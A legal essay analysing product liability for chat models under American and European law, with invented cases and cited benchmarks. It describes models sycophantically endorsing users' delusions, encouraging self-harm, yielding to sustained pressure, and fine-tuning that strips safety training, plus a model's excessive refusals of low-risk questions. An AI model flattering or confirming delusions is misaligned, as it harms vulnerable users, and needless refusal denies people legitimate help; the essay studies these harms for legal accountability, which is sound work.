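Even with every record intact, the model may not give the same reply again. A chat model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one partly at random. A different word early in a reply can change everything after it. Providers can turn off the random choice, but replies can still vary because servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the group affects how numbers are rounded. In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one model the same prompt 1,000 times with the random choice off and got 80 different answers.

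The sensible procedure is to load the logged conversation into the snapshot, stop just before the harmful reply, and have the model generate that reply many times to estimate how often it is harmful. If a version gives a harmful reply in 3 percent of runs, an expert who tries it 20 times has about a 54 percent chance of seeing no harmful reply (0.97^20). It takes 99 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. A few harmless reruns are therefore poor evidence for the provider, and they don't show that the logged reply never happened.

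### One timeline under American law

A hypothetical case shows why the date matters. A provider releases a companion model on March 1, 2027, and a man signs up that day. An update on April 10 makes the model more agreeable, and on April 20 it endorses his belief that his medication is poison. He stops taking the medication and is hospitalized with psychosis. The provider issues a patch on April 30. In reruns, the March version endorses such beliefs once in 1,000 attempts and the April 10 version once in 20.

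On the strictest reading of the time-of-sale rule, the court judges the model as of March 1, when he got access to it. If the March version was reasonably safe, his product claim fails, even though the version he used on April 20 was not. He can still sue for negligence, but he has to prove that the provider was careless in making or releasing the update. A woman who signed up on April 12 and got the same reply would keep her product claim, although the danger and the provider's conduct were the same in both cases. The rule protects sellers from blame for what happens to goods after they leave the seller's control, but here the seller made the change itself.

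If the court treats each update as a new distribution, it judges the April version as of April 10, and the man's product claim survives. The parties can then use evidence of any safer design available by that date. The Restatement's wording allows this reading because it covers "distribution" as well as sale. But the court must decide how much change makes an update a new distribution. A provider that corrects a spelling mistake in the system prompt on April 18 has not meaningfully distributed a new product. A court could avoid this problem by using only the date of the change that the plaintiff blames.

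A plaintiff could go further and argue that the provider distributes the model in every conversation, which would move the date for judging its safety to April 20. The extra ten days would matter if, for example, users complained about the new version on April 14. But a product claim that follows the provider's conduct day by day looks much like a negligence claim about running a service, and the provider would use that resemblance to argue that the model isn't a product.

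American courts have not settled on one of these readings. The choice matters less if the fault already existed on March 1, because every reading covers it unless the safer design became practical only later.

### When a jury may hear about the patch

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally keeps the April 30 patch from the jury. If a company takes a measure after an injury that would have made the injury less likely, a plaintiff cannot use that measure to prove negligence, a defect, or the need for a warning. One reason for the rule is that a repair is not an admission of fault, since careful companies also learn from accidents. The other is that companies might put off repairs if plaintiffs could use them as proof.

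The rule still lets a plaintiff use the patch to challenge a witness's credibility or, if the provider disputes them, to prove ownership, control or the feasibility of a precaution. If an engineer testifies that no filter could have caught this conversation without ruining the service, the plaintiff can point to the filter the provider installed ten days later. A well-advised provider will concede that the patch was feasible and argue only that nobody could reasonably have expected the provider to install it sooner.

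For a product that changes every week, the cutoff date in Rule 407 determines which changes the rule can exclude from evidence. A 1997 amendment made clear that the cutoff is the injury, not the sale. Suppose the provider also issues minor patches every Monday, including April 19 and April 26. In the man's case, Rule 407 does not exclude the April 19 patch, but it does exclude the April 26 patch if that patch would have made his injury less likely. If another user is hurt on April 28, the rule doesn't apply to the April 26 patch, because it came before that injury. A judge trying both claims together would have to tell jurors to consider that patch for one plaintiff and ignore it for the other. The cutoff is even harder to apply when harm is gradual. If a user's delusions grew over three months of conversations, the parties will argue about which day the injury happened, because moving the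 date by a week admits or excludes another patch.

Rule 407 limits what a jury hears, but it does not stop a plaintiff's lawyers from obtaining evidence of a later repair from the company before trial. Many federal courts also apply the rule only to the repair and not to the investigation that led to it. Under that reading, a jury could see parts of OpenAI's published account of its sycophantic update even if it could not hear about the rollback.

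State courts have their own evidence rules. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court let jurors in a strict liability case hear that the maker of an off-road vehicle had later switched the gear box from aluminum to iron. The court doubted that a mass producer would risk many more lawsuits by forgoing an improvement just to keep evidence out of one. That reasoning is even stronger for a hosted model, because delaying a patch leaves every user exposed. A plaintiff who can choose between state and federal court in California therefore has a reason to prefer state court.

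### Continuing control in European law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 directive and includes software in its list of products. Its recitals precede the articles and guide judges in reading them. Under recital 13 of the version prepared for signature, *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software is a product whether it sits on a device or runs in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The same recital excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, so a provider can still argue in Europe that a single false sentence is information and not a fault in the software.

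The European Union's directive differs from American law mainly in treating a product as within its manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. A court assessing the product's safety considers the moment it left that control as well as the moment it went on the market. The provider of a hosted model normally keeps control until it switches the model off.

In the invented case, the man's sign-up date does not matter. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. Under Article 11, that defense is unavailable if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, including an update. The provider is liable if the April version was less safe than the public is entitled to expect and that defect caused the injury.

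Suppose instead that the provider had changed nothing since March 1, but users had found a way of talking that made the model endorse delusions. The directive does not oblige anyone to supply updates, but the provider also loses the time-of-sale defense if the defect consists in the lack of an update "necessary to maintain safety" and the provider could have supplied one. Recital 51 explains this mainly through cybersecurity, so a provider could argue that legislators meant security holes, not flattery. The article's wording is broader, however, and a recital can't override it. American law generally doesn't require sellers to improve goods they have already sold, so the European user is better off here.

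The provider can still try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product; showing that it didn't know about the defect itself isn't enough. Some EU member states don't allow this defense. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

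The European Union's directive has no counterpart to Rule 407. Under the directive, courts weigh a recall or other safety measure, among other circumstances, when deciding whether a product was defective. Under its recitals, neither a safety measure nor an update is enough by itself to show that the earlier version was defective. A European judge can therefore give some weight to the April 30 patch, which an American federal jury might never hear about.

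### Damage, disclosure and presumptions

The European Union's directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that the owner doesn't use for work. Personal injury includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health," which matters for products that harm people through conversation. Recital 21 describes this as damage that a doctor has certified, that affects the person's general health and that could require treatment. The man with psychosis would qualify, but someone whom a companion app left miserable for a week, without a diagnosis, probably would not. The directive doesn't cover financial loss on its own, and compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law.

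The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Once she presents enough to make her claim plausible, the court must order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate and with trade secrets protected. Under the European Union's recitals, this includes documents the provider has to create by compiling information it already holds. A court could therefore order the provider to produce a dated list of every version that served one user's account, in a form a judge can follow.

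Under Article 10, a court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The provider fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent this kind of damage. Recital 46 gives the example of a product that cannot keep the logs the law requires.
- An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.

If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court also presumes that the defect caused it. Claimants who face excessive difficulty because of technical or scientific complexity need only show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. Recital 48 adds that in a case about an AI system, the claimant doesn't have to explain how the system works to show that the difficulty is excessive. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for this threshold,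 and Reed Smith questions whether the directive permits that. The provider can rebut any of these presumptions.

The presumption for withheld evidence may not cover evidence that the provider has deleted. The duty to disclose covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal," so a provider that deleted the April snapshot in May, before anyone complained, may reply that it has nothing to disclose. The claimant would then have to find a logging duty that the provider had breached, or rely on the rule about excessive difficulty. The directive leaves most sanctions for failing to disclose to national law, so the result may vary between member states.

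### The starting date and older models

The directive applies to products that go on the market after December 8, 2026. The original text had "9 December," which left one day on which neither the old directive nor the new one would have covered a new product. A correction in May 2026 closed that gap.

A directive takes effect through national laws, and states have been slow to pass them. Reed Smith found in late summer 2026 that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, 12 states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany has since finished. Its parliament passed the law on October 8 and the official gazette published it on October 27, but Austria still had only a ministry's draft on December 4 (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). The German law expressly covers apps, cloud services and AI systems,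 and Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that courts will have to decide when a software fault justifies damages. The Dutch government's *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (2026) shows that a bill was still before parliament in September.

If a state is late in putting the directive into national law, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. National judges must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the person may have a claim against the state for the delay.

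Many chat models will be released before December 9, 2026, and updated after it. The 1985 directive continues to govern products that were on the market before that date, and lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software at all. Under recital 40 of the new directive, though, a product that its maker substantially modifies through an update counts as newly supplied on the day of the change. If the model in the invented case had been released on March 1, 2026, and still updated on April 10, 2027, a substantial update would, on this reading, bring it under the new directive and start a new ten-year limit on claims (25 years for injuries that are slow to appear).

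An update is substantial if product safety law treats it as such. Where that law sets no threshold, the European Union's directive applies a two-part test. The update must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and it must create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or raise the risk. Turning a homework helper into a romantic companion would probably meet both conditions. The more agreeable tone of April 10 clearly raised the risk, but the provider could point to a 2026 risk assessment in which it expected regular changes of tone. A provider that predicts many future changes in its risk assessment may therefore keep an old model under the old law for longer, so claimants should ask for that assessment early.

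A second argument applies whatever the size of the update. A product goes on the market when someone first makes it available in the Union, and each toaster, for example, has its own date. The directive does not specify whether a hosted model has one date or a separate date for each customer, so a person who signs up in 2027 could argue that the provider first supplied her copy of the service that year. The provider would reply that there are no copies, only one service that has been available since 2026. That reply would be much weaker if the provider had replaced the weights with those of a new model and kept the old brand name.

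### When someone else changes the model

The version that did the harm may also be one the original developer never made, because someone else fine-tuned the model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, often to give a model a specialty or a personality, and it can accidentally weaken the model's safety training. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, removed much of its safety training. Fine-tuning on harmless examples also weakened the safety training, but to a lesser extent.

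American courts have long ruled on injuries from altered machines. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-molding machine so that workers could reach inside, and a worker's hand was crushed. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for injuries caused by a substantial change that made a safe machine dangerous. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), which involved a meat grinder with its guard removed, the same court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn users about the danger of a foreseeable alteration. A developer of open weights can cite *Robinson* if a stranger trains away the model's refusals. A plaintiff can answer with *Liriano*, since research like Qi's makes the danger easy to foresee. The plaintiff could also argue that safety training which ten examples can undo was a poor design from the start,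 but a court would ask whether a sturdier one existed. Legislators may settle part of this, since the AI LEAD Act relies on substantial modification and the Future of Life Institute's model bill defines substantial alteration.

Under the European Union's directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer. Changes that the manufacturer authorizes others to make are within its control. A company that fine-tunes a hosted model through the provider's own paid service is probably acting within the provider's control, so the provider remains liable as well. This is less clear for someone who downloads and modifies open weights. A license that permits modification might count as authorization, but under recital 18 a manufacturer should not be treated as consenting merely because it made integrating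 another component technically possible or did not prohibit it.

A modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect relates to a part the modification did not affect. This is easy to apply to a machine with a new motor and old brakes. Full fine-tuning can adjust weights throughout the model, so there may be no unaffected part. Some methods leave the original weights alone and add a small new set, but the two sets produce each reply together. The modifier's best evidence would be a rerun of the model from before fine-tuning that shows the same harmful behavior at about the same rate, which is another reason to keep a copy of that version.

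The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university group that posts weights for anyone to use, change and share would probably qualify. If a company then builds those weights into a paid app, the company, not the university group, is liable for their defects. Supplying software for a price is commercial, and so is supplying it in return for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility. The exemption is harder to apply to a company that gives weights away to win customers for its cloud service. Januschewsky, who makes software himself, would not rely on the exemption for a free tool on his own firm's website, because he thinks the business setting matters more than the price, but he isn't sure.

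## Proving a design defect

Once the parties know which version produced the harmful conversation, the injured person has to show what was wrong with its design. Most practical alternative designs change something the provider chooses, such as the system prompt or the safety filter, even though the provider may object that nobody designs a model's weights.

California law is a useful guide because several large providers are based in California and its courts accept two kinds of proof. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court held that a design is defective if either the product fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect or the design's benefits do not outweigh its risks. A plaintiff can argue both in the same case.

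### What an ordinary user expects

The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), a standard jury instruction, contains the consumer expectations test. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant made, distributed or sold the product, that it performed less safely than an ordinary consumer would have expected, and that this failure was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The test also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. Jurors consider what a hypothetical reasonable consumer would expect, so the plaintiff's own expectations don't matter.

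The judge must first decide whether ordinary consumers can form minimum expectations about the product's safety in the circumstances of the accident. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court observed that people expect a car not to explode at a stoplight but have no settled idea of how its frame should behave in a particular collision. A claim about the frame therefore requires weighing risks and benefits. The consumer expectations test can still apply to a complex product, because even a complicated machine can fail in a way that anyone would recognize as unsafe.

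A plaintiff who gets the consumer-expectations instruction has an advantage. Jurors rely on their own experience, and neither side can normally call an expert to tell them what consumers expect. The maker also cannot defend itself with expert evidence that the design did more good than harm. Plaintiff Magazine's *Products-liability jury instructions* calls the risk-benefit instruction a "tougher path" for plaintiffs and points out that jurors apply consumer expectations with hindsight.

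Most jurors will know chat models, and all will have a lifetime's experience of conversation. If a model encourages a suicidal boy to kill himself, they won't need an expert to tell them that it fell below a minimum standard. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, argues that researchers should judge models as courts judge people, by what a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances. Her argument is about building and testing models, but a plaintiff's lawyer could apply it to product defects. A machine that speaks warmly and remembers a user's troubles leads people to expect at least the concern a stranger would show.

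Comparing a model with a person helps less when the fault is subtler. A friend may go along with a bad plan out of kindness, while a therapist shouldn't. Users know which standard to expect from a character that calls itself a licensed therapist, like the one Sewell Setzer talked with, but a general assistant gives no such signal. Its provider will say that users know chat models make mistakes, and that anyone with a medical question knows to ask a doctor. Few people have a firm idea of how a model should behave after two hundred messages, or how it should balance honesty against warmth. A judge could reasonably decide that a claim about gradual flattery is more like one about how a car's frame holds up in a crash, where consumers have no clear expectations, than one about a car exploding at a stoplight, where they do.

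The provider also sells the same model for homework, coding and companionship, so there is no single ordinary use. The instruction lets jurors consider how the plaintiff actually used the product, if that use was foreseeable. A company that advertises a model for everything will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a conversation about despair. If the model is a specialist tool, such as one for oncologists, jurors lack the experience to judge what its users expect, so an expert may testify about those expectations.

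One weakness of the test is that expectations can fall as a danger becomes well known. Someone who has read about a dozen chatbot lawsuits may expect less of a chat model than someone who signed up in 2023, so a provider could benefit from its industry's bad reputation. California's second test limits this problem, because a product that meets expectations is still defective if its design contains an "excessively preventable danger." The European Union's directive instead uses the safety a person is *entitled* to expect, which may be more than the public does expect.

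### Weighing risks against benefits

Instruction 1204 contains the risk-utility test, which California calls the risk-benefit test. In the wording that the Judicial Council of California circulated in a 2019 draft, the plaintiff has to prove that the defendant supplied the product, that the plaintiff suffered harm, and that the design was a substantial factor in causing it. Jurors must then find for the plaintiff unless the defendant proves that the benefits of the design outweigh its risks. They consider these factors:

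- **The gravity of the potential harm.** For a chat model, this runs from a wasted afternoon to psychosis or death.
- **The likelihood of the harm.** This depends on how often the model gives a dangerous reply in conversations of this kind, and on how often such a reply leads to an injury. The provider's logs are usually the best evidence of the former.
- **The feasibility of a safer design at the time of manufacture.** With a model that changes monthly, the parties will argue about what that time was.
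- **The cost of the alternative.** This includes engineers' time and the computing power for any extra checks.
- **The disadvantages of the alternative.** A safer model may refuse harmless requests, collect more personal data or simply be less useful.

The judge can add other relevant factors. In *Bell v. BMW* (2010), a California appeals court let jurors consider a car's looks, reasoning that much of a car's perceived benefit comes from its appearance. A provider could make the same argument about a chat model's personality, since many people choose a model partly because they enjoy talking to it.

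The Restatement (Third) reverses the burden of proof. As Gabison and Xian explain, the plaintiff has to show that the maker could have used a reasonable alternative design that was safer, economically feasible and practical. In Texas, the plaintiff must also prove that the product's risks outweigh its utility, under the Texas Supreme Court's decision in *Genie Industries, Inc. v. Ricky Matak*. In that case, a portable lift tipped over and killed a worker. The worker's family had some evidence of a safer design, but they lost because the court found no evidence that the lift was unreasonably dangerous.

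The burden of proof matters most when evidence is missing. Suppose the provider has deleted the model snapshot, and nobody can measure how many harmless conversations a better filter would have interrupted. In California, the provider has then failed to prove that its design was worth the risk, while in Texas the plaintiff could lose for lack of the same evidence. Even in California, a careful plaintiff will propose a specific alternative design. *The Safety Dance* (Bochner, 2006) describes the state's courts as alternating on whether a plaintiff must produce evidence of one.

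### Alternatives the provider already had

An earlier snapshot of the model is often the strongest alternative design, because the provider has already built it and served it to the public. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the previous GPT-4o in April 2025, so feasibility and cost would be hard to dispute. The plaintiff's expert would run the harmful conversation, and many similar ones, through both versions and compare how often each gives a dangerous reply. Rule 407 may keep evidence of a later rollback from the jury, but the older version's existence isn't a later repair, because that version was in use before the injury. The provider will answer that the new version was better at other things. That is a fair answer if test results support it, so the expert should also compare the two versions on ordinary tasks.

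A newer model from the same company is weaker evidence. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT-4o with its successor, ChatGPT-5, in 56 conversations. The conversations started from 14 opening messages about conspiracies, mania or psychosis, and invented science. Another AI model then played the user for 20 turns, and two research assistants graded every reply. On ChatGPT's website, ChatGPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behavior per turn as ChatGPT-5, weighted by severity. But ChatGPT-5 came out in August 2025, so it can't by itself prove that OpenAI could have supplied the same behavior in April. The sample was also small, with 14 conversations for each combination of model and access route, and the two graders agreed only moderately.

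In the same study, ChatGPT models behaved differently through the API than on the website. This matters because expert witnesses would normally test a model through its API, where they can automate the work. ChatGPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the API and referred users to outside help one-fortieth as often, while ChatGPT-5 behaved slightly better. When the researchers retested one API model two months later, the result reversed. An expert who used only the API could therefore overestimate or underestimate how badly the product that the injured person used behaved.

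Changing the system prompt costs almost nothing, and an expert can test a new prompt on the same snapshot. The provider will likely object that telling a model to stop flattering people makes it cold. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for that objection. In each of its 500 scenarios, a simulated user presses a model over ten turns to agree with something, to praise weak work or to mishandle the user's feelings. An AI judge scored sycophancy separately from whether the model acknowledged those feelings appropriately. The eight models tested tended to give in under sustained pressure, but when told to put accuracy first, they became cold and dismissive instead. Because the researchers favored scenarios that a separate model had failed, the failure rates are weak evidence of how models behave in everyday conversations, and the comparison between prompts is more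 useful to a court.

A narrower instruction might preserve more of the model's warmth. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compared conversations in which the user was deluded with matched ones in which the user was only distressed. Among the open-source models, 73 to 81 percent of the replies that comforted a deluded user also confirmed the delusion or helped the user do something harmful, compared with 28 to 38 percent for distressed users. A prompt that changed only how the model responds to signs of delusion could therefore remove much of the danger and leave most ordinary comfort unchanged. The plaintiff's expert would still have to show that the model can recognize those signs.

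Removing persistent memory is also easy. Kirgis and colleagues used ChatGPT's temporary chats to keep their conversations separate, so OpenAI can hardly argue that a mode without memory is infeasible. The parties would dispute whether it should have been the default, at least for vulnerable users. The expert would rerun the harmful conversation with and without the user's stored memories. General research is only a starting point. Benchmarks such as *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) test for sycophancy caused by stored memory, but OpenAI found no evidence that memory broadly increased flattery in its April 2025 update. The provider can also argue that memory is useful and sometimes protective, since a model with a record of a user's suicide attempt can respond more carefully the next time the user sounds hopeless.

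### A rival's model

If another company's model handles the same conversation safely, the danger looks avoidable. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of crisis responses. Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm and a checklist for each one, with items such as recognizing the crisis, calming the person and naming a suitable hotline. The researchers checked three AI judges against clinicians, then used them to score 25 models.

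The best model, Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4 percent of the criteria, weighted by importance. The median was 71.4 percent and the lowest score was 41.2 percent. Most models avoided saying anything harmful, but many failed to do enough. In 35.3 percent of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, it still missed at least one of the specified steps toward help. The best model scored 74.6 percent on calming the user, compared with a median of 46.0 percent, and 84.6 percent on safety disclaimers, compared with a median of 8.3 percent.

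Differences also appear among less similar models. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) tested each of four models on 36,780 simulated crisis messages. During early distress, before an open crisis, between 26.0 and 76.4 percent of replies improved the situation, depending on the model.

Such figures show that someone has built a model that behaves better, but not how the defendant could have done so. Rein and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not identify why the other models leave these steps out. A provider can't install a competitor's secret weights, so the plaintiff's expert has to name something the provider could have copied, such as a training method or a type of filter. The provider will also question the benchmark. Meta developed the winning model and partly owns Scale AI, which produced the benchmark. The rankings are sensitive to reply length,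 and the researchers could reliably distinguish the models in only 11 of the 24 pairs that were adjacent in the rankings.

A safer competing model may also be less useful. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) tested Ash, a mental health chat model made by Slingshot AI, where most of the researchers work. On prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, Ash produced potentially harmful content 6.2 percent of the time, compared with 18 to 52 percent for six general-purpose models. But when the researchers asked questions about suicide that clinicians had rated as very low risk, three versions of GPT-5 answered directly every time, while Ash did so in about 5 percent of attempts. That caution may suit a therapy app, but it would obstruct a student writing about suicide statistics, and the provider of a general assistant could fairly count it as a disadvantage.

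Providers will also want to cite industry practice. In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), the California Supreme Court held that a maker can introduce evidence of industry custom if other companies' choices reflect genuine research into the balance of safety, cost and usefulness, but not merely to show that it did no worse than its competitors. A provider that omits safety disclaimers therefore gains little by proving that most rivals omit them, unless it can show that those rivals studied disclaimers and found them unhelpful.

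### Session limits and age checks

The case for limiting session length is that models tend to get worse as a conversation goes on. *SPINE* (2026) had an AI model argue with other models for up to 25 turns, pressing false assumptions and unethical requests. Every model tested gave way more often as the conversation lengthened. *DistressBench* found that models scored lower on conversations with several turns (68.5 percent) than on single exchanges (74.2 percent), but did not establish why.

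Neither result identifies a safe limit. A court would need the provider's data on how the rate of dangerous replies changes as a conversation gets longer, and some reason to think that a break would have helped this user. The provider will point out that anyone can immediately start a new conversation, that programmers need long sessions, and that a cutoff could leave a user without support in the middle of a crisis. A limit only on conversations with companion characters, or a new safety check after a set number of messages, would avoid some of those objections.

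An age check supports a design defect claim only if it would have kept the injured user out or moved them to a safer version. Sewell Setzer was old enough for Character.AI's age rating, so confirming his age would have changed nothing unless the company had also raised the minimum age or restricted what younger users could do. The plaintiff's alternative design therefore has to combine an age check with a rule that excludes or restricts younger users. The plaintiff also needs evidence of how many minors used the service, how accurately the check identifies them and how easily they can get around it. The provider's main answer is privacy, because checking everyone's age may mean collecting identity documents or face scans from adults. Methods that estimate age will also wrongly restrict some adults.

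### A crisis filter in numbers

A crisis filter looks for signs that a user is in danger. To judge one, a court needs to know the share of real crises it misses and the share of harmless conversations it interrupts. Independent test sets help measure both. *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) includes 600 clinician-labeled examples for evaluating detection of seven kinds of crisis, including suicidal thoughts and domestic violence. The labels also cover when the crisis happened, which matters because a filter shouldn't treat a story about a crisis ten years ago as an emergency.

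In a hypothetical case, a provider has 10 million weekly users who each have one conversation a week, and 10,000 of them are in crisis. Without a filter, the model gives a dangerous reply in 2 percent of crisis conversations, or 200 a week. A filter lowers the rate to 0.2 percent, or 20 a week, but also raises a false alarm in 0.5 percent of the other 9,990,000 conversations. It therefore prevents 180 dangerous replies a week and interrupts 49,950 harmless conversations.

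Each side can truthfully cite these results in its favor. The provider would say it has to interrupt about 278 harmless conversations to prevent one dangerous reply, while the plaintiff would say a typical user would see a false alarm about once in four years.

Judge Learned Hand's formula for negligence can be used to compare the two. A company is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. *Operational Agency* (2026) connects the formula to the risk-utility test and counts content filters among the precautions. In the example, the filter is worthwhile if 180 times the average harm from a dangerous reply exceeds the cost of running the filter plus 49,950 times the cost of an interruption. The table leaves out the running cost and values a death at $10 million purely for illustration.

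| What a dangerous reply leads to | Average harm per reply | Harm prevented per week | The filter is worthwhile if an interruption costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bad night, worth $50 | $50 | $9,000 | $0.18 |
| One death per 100,000 replies | $100 | $18,000 | $0.36 |
| One death per 1,000 replies | $10,000 | $1,800,000 | $36 |

If the filter adds a hotline number below the normal reply, the interruption might be valued at a few cents of the user's attention, and the filter is worthwhile in every row. If it ends the conversation and the user loses half an hour's work, the loss might be valued at $10, and the filter is worthwhile only in the last row. Running expenses matter in the less serious cases. At a tenth of a cent per conversation, the filter costs $10,000 a week, which is more than the value of all the harm it prevents in the first row but hardly changes the result in the last.

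The calculation shows where the parties should focus their evidence, even though jurors won't fill in a table like this and many people would object to pricing a death. The outcome depends heavily on how often a dangerous reply leads to serious injury, which is the hardest number to know. It also depends on what the filter does when it raises an alarm, which the provider can change. A plaintiff should therefore propose the mildest interruption that still works, and test it, because showing a hotline number below a dangerous reply may prevent less harm than blocking the reply.

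The invented rates are close to real ones. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, compared with 0.1 percent in crisis in the example. Stamatis and colleagues had clinicians review 600 random conversations with Ash, a mental health app, without seeing the AI judge's verdicts. The judge had flagged all 6 that involved suicide or self-harm and 5 of the other 594, a false alarm rate of 0.84 percent. At that rate, the invented filter would interrupt about 84,000 harmless conversations a week. However, this judge audits conversations afterward instead of filtering them live, and people using a mental health app may sound more like people in crisis than people asking for recipes do.

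Ash also has a live filter. Across 20,000 conversations, clinicians confirmed 80 cases of suicidal thoughts or self-harm that the filter had missed, but the model itself had already given crisis resources in 77 of them. A filter therefore adds less to a well-trained model than to a poor one, and a provider with good evidence about its model could defend using a cheaper filter or even none.

### The whole model or one use of it

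A provider will want jurors to weigh everything its model does. In the invented example, they would weigh 200 dangerous replies a week against the benefits of 10 million conversations, and almost any popular model would pass. The plaintiff will want jurors to consider only conversations with people in crisis, where the filter prevents nine-tenths of the dangerous replies and interrupting someone does little harm.

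Instruction 1204 refers to the benefits and risks of the product's "design," which could support either view. Its factors support a more sensible comparison, because they include the cost and disadvantages of a safer alternative. Under this comparison, jurors count every benefit that the alternative would reduce, whoever receives it, and leave out those it wouldn't affect. Adding a filter doesn't take away the model's help with homework, so that help shouldn't count in favor of leaving the filter out. The 49,950 interruptions should count, even though they affect people who weren't in crisis. If the alternative is a system prompt that makes the model colder in every conversation, jurors have to consider its effect on all uses, which is mostly unnecessary for a prompt that applies only when a user shows signs of delusion.

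The comparison gets harder if the plaintiff argues that the provider should not have offered a general-purpose model as a companion. Because the alternative removes that use entirely, jurors have to decide what it is worth to the people who enjoy it safely. Foreseeability limits such claims, since sellers need not guard against "every conceivable mode of use and abuse," according to the Restatement's comment m, quoted in the Judicial Council of California's *Civil Jury Instructions (CACI) Revisions* (2010). A company that sells a math tutor has a good argument that it could not foresee a user evading its restrictions to turn it into a therapist, but a company that advertises an always-available friend does not have a good argument that it could not foresee companionship use.

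Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), thinks that products liability is poorly suited to models with so many uses. He prefers negligence, partly because it takes more account of benefits to people other than the user, and he criticizes product law's special focus on consumers. Some California decisions support that criticism because they describe the disadvantages of an alternative design as consequences for "the product" and "the consumer." If a stricter filter stopped a chemist from developing a drug, that wording might leave out the harm to patients who would have benefited from it.

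The objection is weaker for the alternative designs at issue in most chatbot injury cases. A crisis filter or a prompt that reduces flattery mainly affects the people talking to the model, so a consumer-focused test captures most of the disadvantages. California courts have said that when liability depends on proving a design defect, there is "no practical difference" between negligence and strict liability. The instruction's open-ended last factor would let a judge tell jurors to consider benefits to people other than users when those benefits are substantial.

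## Proving a defect when no design choice can be blamed

A design claim works best when the plaintiff can name something the provider should have done differently, such as writing a better system prompt or keeping an earlier version in service. Some dangerous replies can't be explained by a choice like that. A model's weights start out more or less random. A training program gives the model text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Ramakrishnan describes the resulting weights as discovered rather than designed. People choose the data and the scoring but not the individual weights, and engineers often can't say why those weights produced a particular reply.

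An invented case can test the rules scholars have proposed for this problem. A woman with psychosis tells a chat model that an impostor has taken her brother's place and plans to kill her. The provider has instructed the model in its system prompt never to confirm beliefs like this, and the model's training examples followed the same rule. The model confirms the belief anyway and urges her to get out of the house. She climbs out of an upstairs window, falls and breaks her back. When her expert reruns the conversation on the saved snapshot of the model, it confirms the belief about once in 500 attempts. The expert can't explain why, and finds no practical prompt or filter that would have prevented the response.

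A court could leave the injured person without compensation. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, points out that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, compensates people who have been wronged, not everyone who has an accident. He admits that this can be harsh when the defendant probably made a mistake but the system is too complex for anyone to find it. But he doesn't think such cases call for new legislation, because judges already have other ways to deal with them.

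### Inferring a defect from the way the model failed

The malfunction doctrine, in section 3 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, lets a jury infer a defect without identifying it. The incident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect, and not solely the result of something else. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, the driver's seat of a nearly new car collapses backward at a red light, making the driver hit the accelerator. Fire then destroys the seat. The driver doesn't have to show whether the seat was badly designed or badly made, or propose a better design.

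Under the doctrine, the woman would therefore not need the part of a design claim that she can't prove. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, suggested early on that courts could apply the doctrine to AI systems that fail to do what their makers plainly intended. But they were writing about systems that lack basic functionality and should never have reached the market, and they accepted that no model can handle every unusual case correctly. A provider would say that one bad reply in 500 is such a case, while the woman would say that not encouraging a delusion is a basic function of anything that talks with the public.

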